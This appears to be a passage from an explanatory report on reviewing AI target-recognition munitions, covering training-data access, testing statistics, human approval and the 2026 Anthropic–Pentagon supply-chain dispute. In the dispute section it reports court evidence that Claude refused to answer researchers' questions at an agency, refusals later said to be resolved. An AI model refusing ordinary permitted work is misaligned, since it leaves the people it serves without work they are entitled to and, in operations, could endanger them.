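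If the supplier will not hand over the training data, reviewers can ask to inspect it on the supplier's premises or to run their own secret images through the recogniser there. British policy encourages such alternatives where full access is impossible. But testing is a poor substitute for inspection, because a reviewer looking through the training set can notice that it contains no building sites, while a tester has to think of building sites to discover the weakness.

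Secrecy can also restrict access to the evidence. In Britain, a model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and combining many images can raise the classification. University researchers and other outside specialists may then be unable to examine the recogniser. A country that buys the munition from an ally may not receive the data, but British officials must still satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy. As a compromise, the ally could test the recogniser on the buyer's images using its own classified computers and return the scores.

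General-purpose models are even harder to review because a defence ministry that builds one into a weapon usually cannot inspect its training. Companies train these models on vast collections of text and images before any particular buyer has a use for them. The most capable are often called frontier models. British policy requires teams to document the provenance of all training data, including data from third parties. A strict reading would exclude most commercial general-purpose models. The same policy lets suppliers use third-party software if they can give compelling arguments that it has not undermined confidence in the result. A ministry could therefore approve a model based on such arguments because nobody can document where its training data came from.

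Such a model is also harder to test. Testers who cannot search the training data cannot tell whether the data includes their test images, so they need new, unpublished photographs.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed whether such models are reliable enough for weapons and who should decide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. It stated that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up its offer to work together on reliability.

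In February 2026, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He argued that the company's limits could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk.

These positions conflict less directly than the dispute suggests. A use can be lawful even if the weapon is too unreliable for any policy review to approve. A contract for all lawful purposes would not exempt a Claude-based munition from Directive 3000.09, but it would leave the judgement about reliability to the government's reviewers and give the supplier no veto. The department's strongest argument is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to defend a country. Anthropic can reply that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses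 best and need not sell it for a use it considers unsafe. To settle the narrower question of reliability, a reviewer would need to know which tasks the models had failed, under what conditions and how often.

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that his use of one was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other by two votes to one.

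The appeals court was concerned with a different kind of unreliability, in which a model refuses to cooperate. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic had since resolved those refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic's worry about weapons resembles a false alarm in the munition, where the machine attacks when it should not, while the department's worry is closer to a missed tank. A test that reported only one of these error rates would favour one side.

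The court also found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Whatever reviewers think of this case, that reasoning gives them good grounds to ask any supplier how it trained a model.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to Anthropic's request. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department has stopped using the company's products.

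### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Reviewers who cannot get all the evidence still have to decide. Even postponing the decision has consequences, because troops keep using their existing weapons.

Refusal protects people the munition might wrongly strike, who had no say in the matter, and refusing a weapon is easier than withdrawing it once thousands are in service. British policy sometimes requires refusal, because the Ministry of Defence forbids adopting an AI system when the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk. The main objection is that refusal reduces harm only if the alternative is safer. If the commander shells the same farming district with unguided artillery instead, more civilians may die. Reviewers who refuse a weapon should at least list the missing evidence, so that its makers know what would change the decision.

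Reviewers could also approve the weapon only for conditions where the evidence is good. Commanders could then use it without having to trust it where it is untested. But reviewers can be misled if they choose the conditions after seeing the results. Suppose testers fly the munition 15 times in each of 20 conditions, and the true rate of wrong strikes is 5% in all of them. The chance of no wrong strikes in any one condition is 0.95^15, or 46%, so about nine conditions will have a clean record. An approval limited to those nine would seem cautious, but the true rate in them would still be 5%. Testers should therefore fly the munition again in the chosen conditions before anyone relies on the clean records.

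A third possibility is to require a person to approve each strike. People can notice things the recogniser was never trained to look for, such as a white flag or a family beside a tank. How much this helps depends on how well they check. If the recogniser would nominate 19 armoured vehicles and about 10 other vehicles in an area, 34% of its nominations would be wrong. An operator who rejects 80% of the wrong nominations and approves 95% of the right ones reduces that share to about 10%. A tired operator who rejects only 20% of the wrong ones reduces it to about 30%.

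Human approval needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and a good decoy may fool the operator as well as the recogniser. People can also approve a mistake when the display supports it, as Patriot battery crews did in 2003. Testers should therefore measure the operator and the machine together. Requiring approval would probably also make the munition semi-autonomous, and so exempt from the American senior review.

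British policy could understate the remaining risk because it sets the level of approval by residual risk, which assumes that safeguards are in place and working as intended. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases a minister, must approve a project rated critical. A branch of the ministry can itself approve one rated moderate. If a programme office assumes that operators will catch nearly every error, the rating falls and a more junior official may make the decision. Reviewers should ask what the rating would be if operators performed only as well as they did in trials.

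Provisional approval lets some troops have the weapon while testing continues. It should limit the number of launches as well as the time. After 60 clean flights in the approved conditions, testers can rule out a wrong-strike rate above about 5%. At that rate, 20 launches would cause one wrong strike on average, and a ministry can decide whether it would accept that. The launches would add little evidence, because even if all 20 were clean and somebody confirmed what each had hit, the 5% bound would fall only to about 3.7%. Units come to depend on a provisional weapon, so officials find it hard to withdraw. The approval should therefore end on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and renewal should require new evidence.

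Finally, officials may accept the risk because delaying or keeping the existing weapons may be worse. The Ministry of Defence allows a similar comparison under a principle it calls "globally at least equivalent". If AI replaces an older system or a human decision, its assurers may be able to argue that it adds no risk. The argument is strong when the figures are good. A munition that wrongly strikes in 1% of flights is preferable to artillery that hits something unintended in 4% of missions, if both do the same job in the same places.

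Ministries may not have comparable figures. A munition with no wrong strikes in 60 flights could still have a true wrong-strike rate of nearly 5%, so those flights would not show that it is more accurate than the artillery, at 4%. Commanders may also use a weapon more because it is cheap and accurate. At a 1% rate, 1,000 flights would cause 10 wrong strikes, compared with 4 from 100 artillery missions. Officials who accept the risk should record the rate they accepted and the comparison they relied on. British policy already requires senior leaders to keep evidence of such decisions.
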